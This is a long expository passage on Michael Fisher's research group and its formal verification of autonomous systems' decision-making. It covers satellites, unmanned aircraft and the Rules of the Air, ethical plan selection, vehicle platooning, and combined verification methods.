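# Michael Fisher's research group and its influence on formal verification of robots

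## How the group came to verify a robot's decisions, to 2013

Michael Fisher is a computer scientist at the University of Manchester who works on formal verification, the use of mathematics and logic to establish whether a system meets a precisely stated requirement. Unlike testing, which checks a system on only some inputs, verification covers every behaviour that the system, or a model of it, allows. Fisher's group, first at the University of Liverpool and later at Manchester, applied such methods to robots, spacecraft and vehicles that choose their own actions. Its central idea is to prove things about the program that makes the machine's decisions, and leave the motors, the sensors and the outside world to other methods. Louise Dennis and Clare Dixon have been Fisher's longest-standing collaborators on this work.

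Fisher studied at Manchester and finished his PhD there in 1987. The Mathematics Genealogy Project's entry *Michael D. Fisher* lists Howard Barringer as his only advisor. According to the University of Liverpool's *Personal Background* page, he went to Manchester Metropolitan University in April 1993, became a professor there in 1997, and in January 2001 took a chair at Liverpool, where he headed the Logic and Computation group. Since March 2019 he has held a Royal Academy of Engineering Chair in Emerging Technologies, now at Manchester, which provides long-term funding for his post. His current home page, *Michael Fisher*, also lists a 40% secondment to the UK government, advising on robotics and autonomous systems. He is also academic lead of CRADLE, a partnership between the company Amentum and the Manchester Centre for Robotics and AI.

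### From temporal logic to agents

Fisher's thesis was on temporal logic, which adds operators for time to ordinary logic. □p means that p holds from now on, ◇p that p holds at some future moment, and ○p that p holds at the next moment. An engineer can write □(request ⇒ ◇reply) to state that whenever a request arrives, a reply eventually follows. The notation suits programs that never finish, such as the controller of a satellite, because they have no final output to check and the requirement has to cover the whole run.

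One way to verify a requirement like this is to describe the system itself as a formula and prove that the requirement follows from it. Another is model checking, in which a program tests the requirement against every possible execution of a model with finitely many states. Fisher worked on both early on. Linköping University's bibliography *Fisher, Michael* lists a 1989 model-checking paper with Barringer and G. Gough. Fisher's own account of his research, on the University of Liverpool's *Research Highlights* page, begins with executable temporal logic, in which the logical description itself runs as the program, which makes the software "correct by construction". It then moves to temporal resolution, an automated proof method that he introduced and developed over many years with Dixon and others.

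Dixon's career overlapped with Fisher's. She took an MSc at Manchester in 1992 and a PhD in 1995, worked at Manchester Metropolitan until 2000 and joined Liverpool in 2001, according to her staff page, *Clare Dixon*. Michael Wooldridge, a specialist in multi-agent systems, had also been at Manchester Metropolitan at the same time as Fisher, and joined Liverpool in 2000.

The group turned to agents with Rafael Bordini, who had finished a PhD at University College London in 1999. *Model checking agentspeak* (2003), by Bordini, Fisher, Wooldridge and Carmen Pardavila, applied model checking to programs in AgentSpeak, a language for writing agents. A larger project followed, Model Checking Agent Programming Languages, led by Bordini at Durham and Fisher at Liverpool. It aimed to extend the AgentSpeak work to other agent languages, according to the grant summary on UKRI's *Model Checking Agent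 Programming Languages* page. Dennis joined Liverpool in 2006 as a researcher on this project. She came from a lectureship at Nottingham and had earlier done a PhD at Edinburgh on automated proof, according to her CV, *L. A. Dennis*. Matt Webster also worked on the project.

In this literature, an agent is a program that makes its own decisions. A neural network steering a vehicle is an agent, but its reasons for any one action are hard to extract. A *rational* agent holds explicit reasons for its choices. Most rational agents follow the BDI model, short for beliefs, desires and intentions. Beliefs are the agent's information about itself and its surroundings, which may be incomplete or wrong. Desires are its long-term goals, and intentions are the goals it is actively pursuing. A belief in this technical sense is an entry in a data structure, and the approach is workable because a checking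 program can look that entry up.

### An agent on top of ordinary controllers

The group's method needs a robot whose control system is built in layers. *Verifying autonomous systems* (Fisher, Dennis and Webster, 2013), a review article in *Communications of the ACM*, describes three. The bottom layer is hardware, which engineers test in real environments. The middle layer consists of continuous controllers, such as an aircraft's autopilot, which they analyse mathematically and test in simulation. The top layer is an agent that makes the high-level choices. Once the agent has picked a destination, the autopilot can fly there, and the agent steps in again only if the destination changes or something goes wrong.

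Formal verification is applied to the top layer because that layer is small and discrete. An agent usually reacts to whether a sensor reading has crossed a threshold, which is either true or false, rather than to the reading's exact value.

The established alternative was the hybrid automaton, a single model in which each discrete state has its own equations for continuous motion. In *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems*, Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2018) object that such a model is hard to check in parts, because the range of values possible in one state depends on the states before it. The tools also scale badly when the decision-making is complicated. And a hybrid automaton is a model of the robot, not the code that runs on it, which matters to anyone who has to certify the code.

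The number of real machines with a separable decision-maker is less certain. In a 2014 interview, *Michael Fisher on verifying autonomous systems*, Luke Muehlhauser asked for a rough number, and Fisher answered that he had only anecdotal evidence. Engineers in aerospace and the car industry had told him that the pattern was spreading, though often without the word "agent" being used.

### How the tool works

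The programmer writes the agent in Gwendolen, a BDI language designed so that its programs can be verified. A Gwendolen program consists mainly of initial beliefs, goals and plans, and each plan has the form *trigger : guard ← body*. The trigger is an event, usually a new goal or a new belief. The guard lists what the agent must believe for the plan to apply. The body is a stack of steps to carry out.

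The 2013 article illustrates this with a small plan for eating. In Gwendolen's notation it comes out roughly as follows:

`+!eat : {B has_money, ~B has_food} ← +!go_to_shop, buy_food, +!go_home, eat, +eaten;`

The sign `+!` adds a goal, `B` marks a belief, `~` means "not", and a plain `+` adds a belief. If the agent acquires the goal of eating, and believes that it has money but no food, it adds the goal of going to the shop. After achieving that goal, it buys food, an action that it hands to another part of the system. Then it adds the goal of getting home, eats, and adds the belief that it has eaten. The details of walking to the shop are left to other plans or to lower-level controllers.

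Gwendolen programs run in an interpreter written in Java. The interpreter repeatedly takes in new perceptions as beliefs, reads messages, selects an intention and a plan, and carries out the next step. The group built the interpreter with its own toolkit, the Agent Infrastructure Layer, which gives every language made with it the same Java structures for beliefs, goals and intentions.

The last piece is AJPF, or Agent Java PathFinder. It extends Java PathFinder, NASA's checker for Java programs, which replaces the normal Java virtual machine with one that can save its state, back up and try another branch. Because the agent's interpreter is a Java program, AJPF can run the agent through every execution. This is *program* model checking, which examines the program that will run, so no one has to trust that a separate model matches it.

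AJPF takes requirements written in temporal logic with a few extra operators. **B** f holds if f follows from the agent's beliefs, and **G** f if f is among its goals. **I** f holds if f is a goal and the agent has also selected a plan for achieving it. **A** f holds if the agent's action f was the last thing to change the environment. AJPF turns the requirement into an automaton and runs it alongside the program. If some execution violates the requirement, AJPF returns that execution as a counterexample, which the programmer can trace to find the fault.

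The method does not depend on a particular language or model checker. In *Agent Based Approaches to Engineering Autonomous Space Software* (2010), an early paper on the satellite work, Dennis, Fisher and colleagues state in a footnote that they chose Gwendolen only for convenience. The later account also allows for other model checkers.

### From what happens to what the agent believes

Conventional verification of a safety requirement tries to show □¬bad, meaning that nothing bad ever happens. For a robot, this requires a model of the world in which the bad thing might happen. The group proposed checking □**B**¬bad instead, where **B** means "the agent believes". Similarly, they proposed replacing ◇good, the requirement that something good eventually happens, with ◇**B** good.

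Dennis and colleagues explain the new formula in English as meaning that the agent never believes something bad happens. This reading is slightly weaker than the formula, because an agent with no belief about danger either way would satisfy the reading but not the formula. The difference causes little trouble in practice, since AJPF accepts only simple positive statements after **B**. For example, the group verified □(**A** accelerate ⇒ **B** safe) for a car with adaptive cruise control. This means that whenever the car accelerates, it believes that it is a safe distance from the vehicle in front.

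A companion rule covers intentions. Fisher and colleagues write it as

**B**(φ ⇒ ◇bad) ⇒ □¬**I**φ

If the agent believes that achieving φ eventually leads to something bad, it never intends φ. This rule distinguishes accidents a robot causes because its beliefs about the world were wrong from those it causes despite believing that its action would lead to harm. The two kinds look the same from outside. The 2013 article treats excluding the second kind as the most crucial part of verifying an autonomous system.

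The agent's beliefs come mostly from sensors, so a proof that held only for convenient sensor readings would be of little use. The group therefore first reads through the program to find every perception that could reach the agent, then replaces the outside world with a stub that supplies those perceptions at random. Where an ordinary run would pick one random value, AJPF branches and explores every possible value. The result holds for any sensor readings, without assuming how the world behaves.

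Dennis and colleagues used AJPF to check a simulated rescue robot that searches a grid for a person buried in rubble. In each square the robot either perceives a person or does not, and AJPF checks both cases. They verified that whenever the robot believes it can leave, it believes either that it has found someone or that the area is empty. They also verified that, on a three-by-three grid, a robot that never believes it sees a person will eventually believe it has visited every square.

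To draw a conclusion about the actual person from the model-checking result, they assumed that the sensors are right, the motors work, and the person stays still. From these assumptions and that result, an automatic theorem prover derived that the robot eventually finds the person. The proof fails without the assumption that the person stays still. In a detailed simulation, that assumption might have gone unnoticed in the code, but the theorem states it explicitly, so anyone can dispute it.

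The drawback is the number of cases, since every additional sensor value multiplies the combinations. Some combinations look absurd, such as a driver who brakes and accelerates at once. Dennis and colleagues are unsure whether including them is excessive, because a broken sensor could report such a combination.

### The satellite

The group's most substantial early case came from a project on autonomous space software, which ran from December 2008 to May 2012. The 2013 article cites the paper on it as still under review. A satellite in low Earth orbit circles the planet in about 90 minutes and is visible to a given ground station for only 5 to 15 minutes of each pass, which is a good reason to let it handle its own faults. The project's engineers wanted several satellites to move into formation and recover by themselves if a fuel line broke. They had not written the code with verification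 in mind, so it was a fairer test of the group's methods than the rescue robot.

Each satellite had thrusters along three axes, and each thruster had two fuel lines. Conventional control software flew the satellite. A program called the abstraction engine sat between this software and the decision-making agent, and turned streams of numbers into simple beliefs. For example, if fuel pressure at a thruster's output fell below a set level, the abstraction engine added the belief that the thruster was broken. The 2010 paper explains that this job was kept separate because reasoning is slow compared with the flow of data, and an agent that did both could fall behind.

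The separation also made verification easier. Every belief that the agent could receive from outside appeared by name in the abstraction engine's code, so the group could list them all by reading the code. There were four kinds: that the satellite is close to a position, that a thruster is broken, which fuel line a thruster is using, and that a plan for reaching a position is available.

By this point the team had tested the system in simulation, where a "gremlin" program inserted hardware failures at specified points, and on a physical test rig, where people pushed the model satellites off course by hand. The agent's plans for a broken thruster were to switch to the second fuel line if the thruster was on its first, and otherwise to abandon the manoeuvre.

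Model checking found sequences of events that these plans did not cover. In one, the agent had already aborted the manoeuvre when it received a report that a thruster had broken. In another, the agent had repaired a thruster, which then reported a fault again. Dennis and colleagues added a plan for each case. In the first, the agent only withdraws its belief that the thruster is fixed, and in the second it also aborts.

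Both gaps involve information that changes quickly, in an order that a tester would have to think of in advance. AJPF tried every permitted change of belief after every action, so nobody had to think of that order. The paper does not report how many tests were run beforehand, so the case does not show that more testing would also have missed the gaps. But they were real faults in working code that had already been tested in simulation and on a hardware rig.

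The 2013 article reports another bug from the satellite work. If a message told the satellite to move elsewhere while it was recovering from a fault, its goals could interact so that it tried to go to two places at once. The group found the bug when it tried and failed to prove that the satellite would always get back on its path.

With the plans in place, Dennis and colleagues proved a series of results under stated assumptions. One was that the agent eventually believes it is holding its position, provided that the control software always supplies a route on request and that following the route always leads the agent to believe it has arrived. With thruster faults excluded, the check covered 33 states and took 10 seconds on a laptop. With faults possible in all three thrusters, they proved a weaker property, that the agent eventually believes either that it is in position or that a thruster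 is broken. That check covered 16,609 states and took an hour and 19 minutes.

They also wanted to show that a satellite with repairable faults always recovers its position. With three thrusters, the formula became too large to process in reasonable time, so they proved recovery only for faults in the x thruster. They described the technology's slowness as its most urgent problem, and they faced it again when they moved on to convoys of road vehicles. Fisher advised Muehlhauser to keep the agent as small as possible, because the proofs don't scale as well as the rules, which stay readable as their number grows.

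### False beliefs and real effects

None of these proofs establishes that a belief is true or that an action works. In the cruise-control example, a car whose distance sensor is stuck on "safe" would still satisfy □(**A** accelerate ⇒ **B** safe) if it accelerated into the vehicle ahead. The proof covers the car's decisions but does not guarantee a passenger's safety.

Fisher, Dennis and Webster accept the limit and give two reasons for working within it. The first is that nobody can model the real world exactly, so a proof of □¬bad would hold only in the model, and its assumptions about the world would be harder to see. The second is that people are judged in the same way. We call a person's conduct safe if they took account of the information they had and competently chose the safest option they could see, even if things then went wrong. Aircraft certification demands even less of humans.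 It generally assumes that a pilot with proper information will try to keep the aircraft safe, and it does not examine the pilot's intentions, which can't be inspected as an agent's can.

The point about modelling is sound, but it only explains why false beliefs are a hard problem. Someone still has to deal with them, as the article acknowledges. It divides the verification of an autonomous system into whether the choices are right given the beliefs and how accurate the beliefs are, and it addresses only the first. The comparison with people is weaker than it looks, because pilots also have to pass eyesight tests, and the article leaves out the robot's equivalent. The method does help locate faults, since a failure of the verified agent points to its information or its machinery rather than its choices.

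Some descriptions of the work are more ambitious. The Royal Academy of Engineering's *Chair in Emerging Technologies 2019* page describes the goal of proving that such a machine will choose the safest and most ethical option every time. The 2013 method could show only that the machine will choose the option it believes is safest and most ethical.

Dennis and colleagues planned to close some of the gap with probability. They wanted to prove theorems that start from known error rates. If sensors are right 98% of the time and actions work equally often, for example, such a theorem might establish that in 97% of cases the agent never comes to believe it is in a bad state. In 2014 Fisher told Muehlhauser that the group could verify agents or verify probabilities, and was still developing ways to do both at once.

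## Writing rules and ethics as logic, 2011 to 2018

A proof that an agent's decisions meet a requirement is only as good as that requirement, which someone has to write. For an aircraft with no pilot on board, the obvious source is the law that pilots already obey. From 2011 the group tried to express parts of that law in temporal logic, and it later did the same with simple ethical principles.

British policy at the time required unmanned aircraft to meet at least the safety standards of manned ones. Certification assumes a competent human crew, so a manufacturer that replaces the crew with software also needs evidence about the software's decisions. Regulators had not yet settled what evidence they would accept. In *Formal Methods for the Certification of Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, Webster, Fisher and colleagues (2011) asked whether model checking could provide some of this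 evidence by showing that the agent in charge decides as a licensed pilot should. Human behaviour in general is very hard to analyse, so they used the UK's Rules of the Air as their standard for what a pilot should do.

### Three rules out of 15,000 words

The Rules ran to about 15,000 words, plus pictures. Webster and Fisher, working with Neil Cameron and Mike Jump, picked three:

1. When two aircraft approach each other head-on, or nearly so, and might collide, each must turn right.
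2. Near an aerodrome, an aircraft must make all its turns to the left unless told otherwise.
3. An aircraft must not taxi at an aerodrome without permission.

The researchers looked for clear rules and left out any that mention heights or distances, because their model contained neither. They also wanted rules that could conflict, as the first two do when another aircraft appears straight ahead near an aerodrome. They still had to simplify these rules. A pilot can be "told otherwise" by the pattern of traffic, by signals on the ground or by a controller, and the model reduced all of these to one statement that is either true or false.

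They started with a simple model for SPIN, a long-established model checker. One process, the Executive, directs the aircraft, while a sensor unit, a navigation manager and air traffic control send it messages at arbitrary moments. For this model, the second rule became:

□((changeHeading ∧ nearAerodrome ∧ ¬toldOtherwise ∧ ¬objectIsApproaching) ⇒ ¬(direction = Right))

The regulation, as they quote it, has no exception for approaching aircraft. They added one so that avoiding a collision comes first.

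Next they wrote the Executive as a Gwendolen agent with 44 plans. The agent taxies, takes off, navigates, avoids other aircraft and lands. AJPF then checked the same three rules as statements about the agent's beliefs. The head-on rule became □(**B** objectIsApproaching ⇒ **B** direction(right)), and the taxiing rule became □(**B** taxiing ⇒ **B** taxiClearanceGiven).

The belief version of the second rule drops the exception for approaching aircraft. It would therefore contradict the head-on rule if the agent believed that it was changing heading near an aerodrome, without other instructions, while an aircraft approached. Both formulas passed verification, so the agent never holds all those beliefs at once. The program now sets the priority between the two rules, so a reader can't learn it from the formulas alone.

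Webster and colleagues planted a realistic mistake to test whether the check could catch it. They removed the priority, so that the aircraft would start turning right to avoid a collision and then turn left to follow its route. AJPF found the fault when it checked the head-on rule. SPIN took milliseconds to check a rule on the simple model, while AJPF took minutes or hours on the richer agent program.

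An earlier version of the study, *Model Checking and the Certification of Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (Webster, Fisher and colleagues, 2011), also modelled an imperfect sensor. It used PRISM, a model checker that calculates probabilities, on a simple model like the one for SPIN. With a sensor that detected 95% of approaching aircraft, the unmanned aircraft followed the head-on rule on only 87% of paths through the model, probably because a path can contain several encounters and one miss is enough to break the rule. Such probabilities matter for certification, which allows any single fault that could cause a catastrophe to occur at most once in a billion flying hours.

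### The head-on encounter

Two aircraft flying straight at each other move apart if both turn to their own right or both turn to their own left. They risk colliding if one turns right and the other turns left, so the written rule requires both to turn right.

But suppose the other aircraft drops its left wing, which is how a left turn begins. A sensible pilot would also turn left, because turning right would make a collision much more likely. The group's first agent turned right anyway, as the first formula required.

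Webster and colleagues rewrote the sensor unit to report what the other aircraft seemed to intend, and gave the agent extra plans that used this information. The improved agent broke the original formula whenever it turned left, although it was now flying better. They therefore replaced the formula with three, one for each thing that the agent might believe about the other aircraft. The formula for a right turn was:

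□((**B** objectIsApproaching ∧ **B** intention(right)) ⇒ **B** direction(right))

Another required a left turn if the other aircraft intended to go left. The last required the agent to fall back on the written rule and turn right if the other aircraft's intention was unknown. AJPF verified all three.

The new agent disobeys the law if the law is read literally. Webster and colleagues saw no real conflict, because pilots interpret all the Rules with "airmanship", the judgement expected of a competent pilot. On this reading, a rule of the form "in situation A, do B" has an unstated exception when the pilot believes B would probably cause a serious problem.

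That is a fair description of how people follow rules, but the formulas capture very little of it. They cover one exception, which the group had anticipated, and a different emergency would require rewriting them again. A regulator would also have to agree that the three formulas correctly express what "turn right" means.

The rule is also vague. It applies to aircraft that are "approximately" head-on and in "danger of collision", but gives no numbers for either. In the model, both conditions count as met when the sensor unit sends its warning, so the proof does not cover how to judge either condition.

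### Twenty-three properties and a flight simulator

*Generating Certification Evidence for Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Using Model Checking and Simulation* (Webster, Cameron and colleagues, 2014) extended the work to 23 properties. Eight came from the Rules of the Air and 15 from interviews with experts about airmanship. Those 15 included checking the fuel before taxiing and finding a new route when airspace closes.

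The total overstates the variety. Three of the legal requirements became the same formula:

□(**B** intruderAircraft ⇒ ◇**B** flightPhase(emergencyAvoid))

In the formula, if the agent believes that another aircraft is on a collision course, it eventually believes that it has entered its emergency-avoidance phase. This represents the head-on rule, the ban on flying dangerously close to other aircraft, and the commander's duty to take "all possible measures" to avoid a collision. The formula does not include the head-on rule's instruction to turn right. A separate route planner chooses the direction, and the proof assumes that it chooses correctly.

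Webster and colleagues defend the translation by arguing that their agent can do nothing about a collision except enter this phase. That is true of their design, but the translation then reduces a legal duty to whatever the agent can do. The formula also sets no deadline, so an agent that reacted a minute too late would still satisfy it.

They recognised that deadlines were a problem. One rule tells pilots to clear the landing area "as soon as it is possible", which doesn't match temporal logic's "always", "eventually" or "at the next moment". They suggested setting limits, such as five seconds, and using a model checker that handles real time. The number of rules may be a smaller obstacle. By 2012 D. Liu, a master's student at Liverpool, had written 60 of the Rules in temporal logic, but had not verified an aircraft against them.

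Seven of the airmanship properties have the same form. The experts said that a commander must pay attention to air traffic control, which became □◇**B** polled(atc), meaning that the agent never permanently stops polling the air-traffic-control subsystem. The other six require the same for fuel, navigation and so on. Polling a subsystem is less than paying attention to it, but a model checker can check whether the agent does it.

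Another rule forbids flying within 500 feet of people, vessels, vehicles or structures, and the group applied the same distance to other aircraft. To check whether the agent kept this distance, they gave AJPF an explicit model of the positions, speeds and headings of two aircraft flying towards each other. They varied the range of the agent's sensor from about 16,700 to 20,000 feet in one-metre steps, and the agent kept the required distance every time.

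They then compared this model with a detailed flight simulator. At the longest sensor range, the aircraft passed 1,129 feet apart in the model but only 820 feet apart in the simulator. One cause was that the modelled aircraft turned instantly. After the team gave it the simulator's turning rate, 0.83 degrees per second, the model's distance fell to 929 feet. This was still optimistic by 109 feet, although both distances are well above 500 feet.

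Adding detail to the model also narrowed what the check covered. The simpler check covers every message that the sensor might send, whatever the aircraft are doing, while the detailed check covers only encounters in which the other aircraft flies straight and never reacts. Webster and colleagues recommended using several models with different amounts of detail.

The most persuasive result came from a property requiring the agent to eventually delete every belief about its fuel level. An old figure left beside a new one might lead the agent to approve a route that it lacks the fuel to fly. AJPF found a violation in under six minutes. The agent received three fuel readings during a flight but deleted only two. The team added the missing deletion and ran the check again, which took almost two hours.

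Simulator flights had missed this bug because the aircraft always carried enough fuel for the mission. More tests of the same kind clearly would not have helped, though they might have in the satellite project.

Certification would still require separate evidence for the sensors, the planner and the flight controls. AJPF itself would also have to pass a formal assessment before a regulator could accept its results.

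### When no plan is acceptable

People also expect a pilot to break the Rules if that is the only way to save a life, but the agent could break a rule only where a programmer had foreseen the need. In *Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances* (2014), Dennis, Fisher, Webster and Marija Slavkovik, who was then also at Liverpool, gave the agent a way to choose when its normal plans ran out.

Fisher and his colleagues extended Gwendolen into a language named Ethan. An Ethan agent starts with ordinary plans, which the method assumes are ethical and obey the Rules. If none applies, or if the agent has tried them without success, it requests more from a separate planner. The planner labels each new plan with the ethical principles the plan might violate. The agent has a ranking of these principles for each phase of flight and uses it to pick the least bad plan.

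The agent compares two plans by the most serious principle that each might violate. It chooses the plan for which that principle is less serious, however many minor violations the plan involves. If the two plans tie, the agent compares their remaining violations in the same way. The ranking ignores the degree of each violation, so a scratched wing and a wrecked aircraft count equally as damage to the aircraft.

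In one scenario the aircraft is low on fuel and has no safe landing site. The planner offers three options, and a higher number marks a more serious violation:

| Landing site | What the plan puts at risk |
|---|---|
| Field with power lines | Critical infrastructure (4), objects on the ground (3), the 500-foot rule (2), the aircraft itself (1) |
| Field with people in it | People (5), the 500-foot rule (2) |
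| Empty public road | Critical infrastructure (4), the 500-foot rule (2) |

The agent lands on the road. It rules out the field with people because of the 5. The other two sites tie at 4, and it then rules out the power lines because of the 3.

In another scenario, the agent again meets an intruder head-on, but this one copies every attempt to avoid it. The agent turns right, as the law requires, but the intruder is still ahead. The agent then asks for new plans and turns left, which breaks only the turn-right rule. When that fails too, it chooses to return to base rather than make an emergency landing.

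The group verified this scenario with the intruder free to appear or disappear at any point. They proved that if the chosen plan might violate some principle, every other untried plan might violate one at least as serious. Checking each of the four formulas took 21 to 25 seconds and covered 54 states.

These formulas do not test how the agent chooses between options that carry the same kind of risk. Returning to base and making an emergency landing both risk hitting an aircraft, so the formulas would still hold if the agent chose the worse of the two. Dennis and colleagues note that further properties of the same kind can establish that the agent always picks the most ethical option.

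They described the work as preliminary. They had written the planner's answers by hand for each scenario and had added beliefs to the agent only so that AJPF could inspect them. The proof also assumes that the planner's labels are correct. The abstract of the later journal version, *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2016), therefore claims only that the agent picks the most ethical available plan "to the best of its beliefs".

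### A robot that predicts consequences

Alan Winfield, a roboticist at the Bristol Robotics Laboratory, and his colleagues had instead built a "consequence engine", which simulates each action open to a robot and steers it away from the harmful ones. In their test, a person walks towards a hole. The robot normally avoids bumping into people, but here a collision might save the person from falling in. The suggested scores were 0 for a safe outcome, 4 for a collision and 10 for a fall.

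They tried the engine on small wheeled robots, some of which played the humans. The robot running the engine diverted a single "human" from danger every time. When two were in danger, it saved at least one in about 58% of runs, including the 9% in which it saved both.

In *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (2015), Dennis, Fisher and Winfield rebuilt the engine so that AJPF could check it. They put a robot and two humans on a five-by-five grid with a hole in the middle. The robot could move to any square in one step, and each human had a 50% chance of moving towards the hole.

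Using AJPF, the group proved that the robot always reached its goal. They could not prove that the humans always stayed safe, because the hole sometimes lay between the robot and the person who needed help. They therefore proved the narrower claim that if the robot believes a person is in danger and believes it has a safe path to them, it never comes to believe that the person has fallen into the hole.

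They also exported the model to PRISM, which calculated that the first human never fell and the second fell with a probability of about 72%. That figure reflects the set-up more than the ethics, because the robot always began by moving to a far corner, which left it across the hole from the second human. It is weak evidence about Winfield's physical robots, which moved quite differently.

In a cleaner test without the grid, the group gave the engine four unnamed actions, each of which could lead to any combination of four outcomes: a human in the hole, the robot in the hole, a human in a collision, and the robot in a collision. AJPF tried every combination and proved that the engine chooses an action that puts a human in the hole only if all the other actions would too. It also proved that the engine sacrifices the robot only if every alternative would also lose the robot or harm a human.

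This result holds wherever the engine runs, but the engine still depends on its simulator's predictions. It also evaluates only one action ahead, so it might choose a harmless action that leaves only harmful ones. Because the engine always puts outcomes for humans first, Dennis and colleagues could not have it let a robot come slightly too close to a person to avoid the robot's own destruction.

### Checking the ranking itself

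All of these proofs take the ranking as given, so a robot that ranked property above people could pass the same kind of check. The group acknowledged this in the first Ethan paper, which states that the agent chooses its actions but not its principles.

In *Specifying Agent Ethics*, Dennis and Fisher (2024) reject the common answer that once the people affected approve the ranking, a system that follows it is correct by design. Their example is a smart home they had programmed to follow the principle of double effect, a doctrine from Catholic theology. Among other things, the doctrine forbids using a bad consequence as the means to a good one.

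The house was on fire at night and needed to turn on the lights so that people could see their way out. The programmers had given people's safety a value of +10 and having the lights on a value of −1, because lights use electricity. The total was positive, but the −1 made having the lights on a bad consequence, and it was also the means by which people escaped. The principle therefore ruled it out, and the house would not evacuate people.

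Each line of that specification looks reasonable, and Dennis and Fisher think many people would have approved it. The team that built the system could not agree on how to repair it. Dennis and Fisher now lean towards treating electricity use as a side effect of the lights being on, so that it no longer counts as a means of escape.

They conclude that an ethical system needs one kind of check that the program follows its ranking, which the Ethan and consequence-engine proofs establish, and another that the ranking gives the right answer in specific situations. The 2016 study of unmanned aircraft had included a check of the second kind. It added an empty field to the possible landing sites, tried every combination of available sites, and confirmed that the aircraft used a public road only if no empty field was available.

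Dennis and Fisher admit that they did not always check whether a robot's rules matched the values of the people concerned. For a later robot that ranked its tasks by Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, they proved only that the program followed the laws.

Testing situations works well for catching blunders like the house that would not evacuate, where everyone agrees on the answer once they see the problem. It helps less with real dilemmas, because nobody can write down the expected answer. In *Engineering Moral Machines*, a report on a seminar of computer scientists and philosophers, Fisher, List and colleagues say that putting ethics into a form machines can use is a challenge for philosophical research.

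## Combining verification methods on one robot, from 2013

AJPF, the group's model checker for agent programs, was already slow when verifying a single satellite. Vehicle convoys were harder still to verify, because several agents have to coordinate and some requirements set time limits, which AJPF cannot check. The group turned to heterogeneous verification, which means using different methods for different parts of a system and then combining the results into an argument about the whole system.

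### Vehicles in a convoy

In a vehicle platoon, a professional driver leads and the vehicles behind follow under automatic control, normally about five metres apart. To join in the middle, a vehicle sends a request to the leader. The leader tells the vehicle behind the chosen place to open a gap of about 17 metres, and then approves the request. The joining vehicle's driver changes lane manually. Automatic speed control then closes the distance to the vehicle in front, and automatic steering takes over when that distance is below 20 metres.

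Kamali, Dennis and colleagues (2016), in *Formal Verification of Autonomous Vehicle Platooning*, wrote each vehicle's decisions as a Gwendolen agent. One requirement was that a vehicle must not start changing lane before the leader agrees. In simplified notation, they checked:

□(**G** join ∧ ¬**B** agreement) ⇒ □¬**D** change_lane

Here **D** marks an action the agent performs. If the vehicle always has the goal of joining and never believes the leader has agreed, it never starts to change lane.

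AJPF would detect a vehicle changing lane before it receives the agreement, although the formula seems to allow this if the agreement arrives afterwards. AJPF also tries the run that starts the same way but in which the agreement never arrives, and in that run the early lane change would break the formula.

Checking an agent in this way took around 12 hours, and the number of possible combinations of messages and perceptions made checking the whole platoon infeasible. Kamali and colleagues therefore divided the work:

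1. They checked each agent's real code in AJPF. Simple stand-ins supplied the messages from other vehicles and the responses of the vehicle's own controls. These stand-ins had no clocks, so "a reply arrives within three seconds" became "a reply eventually arrives".
2. They built a model of a leader and three vehicles for Uppaal, a model checker that handles time. This model reduced each agent to the messages and commands it exchanges, without its beliefs and goals. A lane change took 20 seconds, give or take five.
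3. They proved a theorem that combines the two sets of results.

Uppaal checked its properties in under three seconds. It confirmed, for example, that a vehicle gets permission to join only after the gap has opened, and that joining takes between 50 and 90 seconds.

For two vehicles, the whole system is V₁ ∥ A₁ ∥ Comms ∥ A₂ ∥ V₂. Each A is an agent, each V is a vehicle's controls and surroundings, Comms carries the messages, and ∥ means "running alongside". A prime marks a simplified version. The requirement has a part φₐ about the agents' beliefs, goals and actions, and a part φₜ about timing. The theorem has three premises:

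- V₁′ ∥ A₁ ∥ Comms′ satisfies φₐ
- V₂′ ∥ A₂ ∥ Comms′ satisfies φₐ
- V₁ ∥ A₁′ ∥ Comms ∥ A₂′ ∥ V₂ satisfies φₜ

If all three hold, the whole system satisfies both φₐ and φₜ.

V′ and Comms′ allow everything the real components can do, and more, so a property that holds for all of their behaviour also holds for the real behaviour. The timing result carries over because the agents' own reasoning is assumed to take no significant time, so removing it does not change when anything happens. The requirements can combine statements about belief and time, but cannot nest one inside the other. "The vehicle finishes within five seconds, and it believes it has started" is allowed, but "the vehicle believes it will finish within five seconds" is not.

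The weak point is A′, the simplified agent, because Kamali and colleagues built the timed model by hand. They derived temporal formulas from the model and verified them on the agent code. This is good evidence that the model corresponds to the code, but it doesn't establish that they match in every respect. They hoped to generate the model automatically.

They also left out the two procedures for delayed communication, one to keep a platoon safe through a short delay and one to break it up after a long one. When they added these procedures, AJPF could no longer verify any property. The proofs therefore cover normal joining and leaving but not this emergency, which a regulator would surely ask about.

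In *Modular Verification of Vehicle Platooning with Respect to Decisions, Space and Time* (2018), Kamali, Linker and Fisher added a controller for changing lanes. Each vehicle has a "reservation", the stretch of road it occupies plus its braking distance. It can also place a "claim" on a neighbouring lane, much as a driver uses an indicator. The controller turns a claim into a reservation only if the claim overlaps no other vehicle's claim or reservation.

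The new controller exchanges the same messages with the agent as before, so the researchers kept the AJPF results and reran only the timing checks. For spatial safety, they reused an earlier computer-checked proof that reservations never overlap. That proof assumes that every vehicle keeps its distance and follows the rules for claims, which are strong assumptions for ordinary traffic. The paper also describes the agent code as unchanged in one place and as having "only minor changes" in another. If the code was edited, the earlier AJPF results do not automatically cover the new version.

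### A home assistant and a handover

Dixon, Webster and colleagues checked the behaviours of Care-O-bot, a robot assistant in an experimental home called the Robot House, against requirements written in temporal logic. Model checking was computationally demanding here too. Webster's model needed about 10,000 megabytes of memory for each safety property, according to *Formal Specification and Verification of Autonomous Robotic Systems* (Luckcuck, Farrell and colleagues, 2019), a survey by members of the group. The model also assumed that the robot's surroundings were known in advance and did not change, which is rarely true of a home.

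*A Corroborative Approach to Verification and Validation of Human--Robot Teams* (2016) describes applying three methods to the same question, how often a robot succeeds in handing an object to a person. In the platoon work, each method had covered a different part of the problem. The robot was BERT 2, at the Bristol Robotics Laboratory. The researchers calculated a success rate with PRISM, the probabilistic model checker, and compared it with results from a simulator and from physical experiments.

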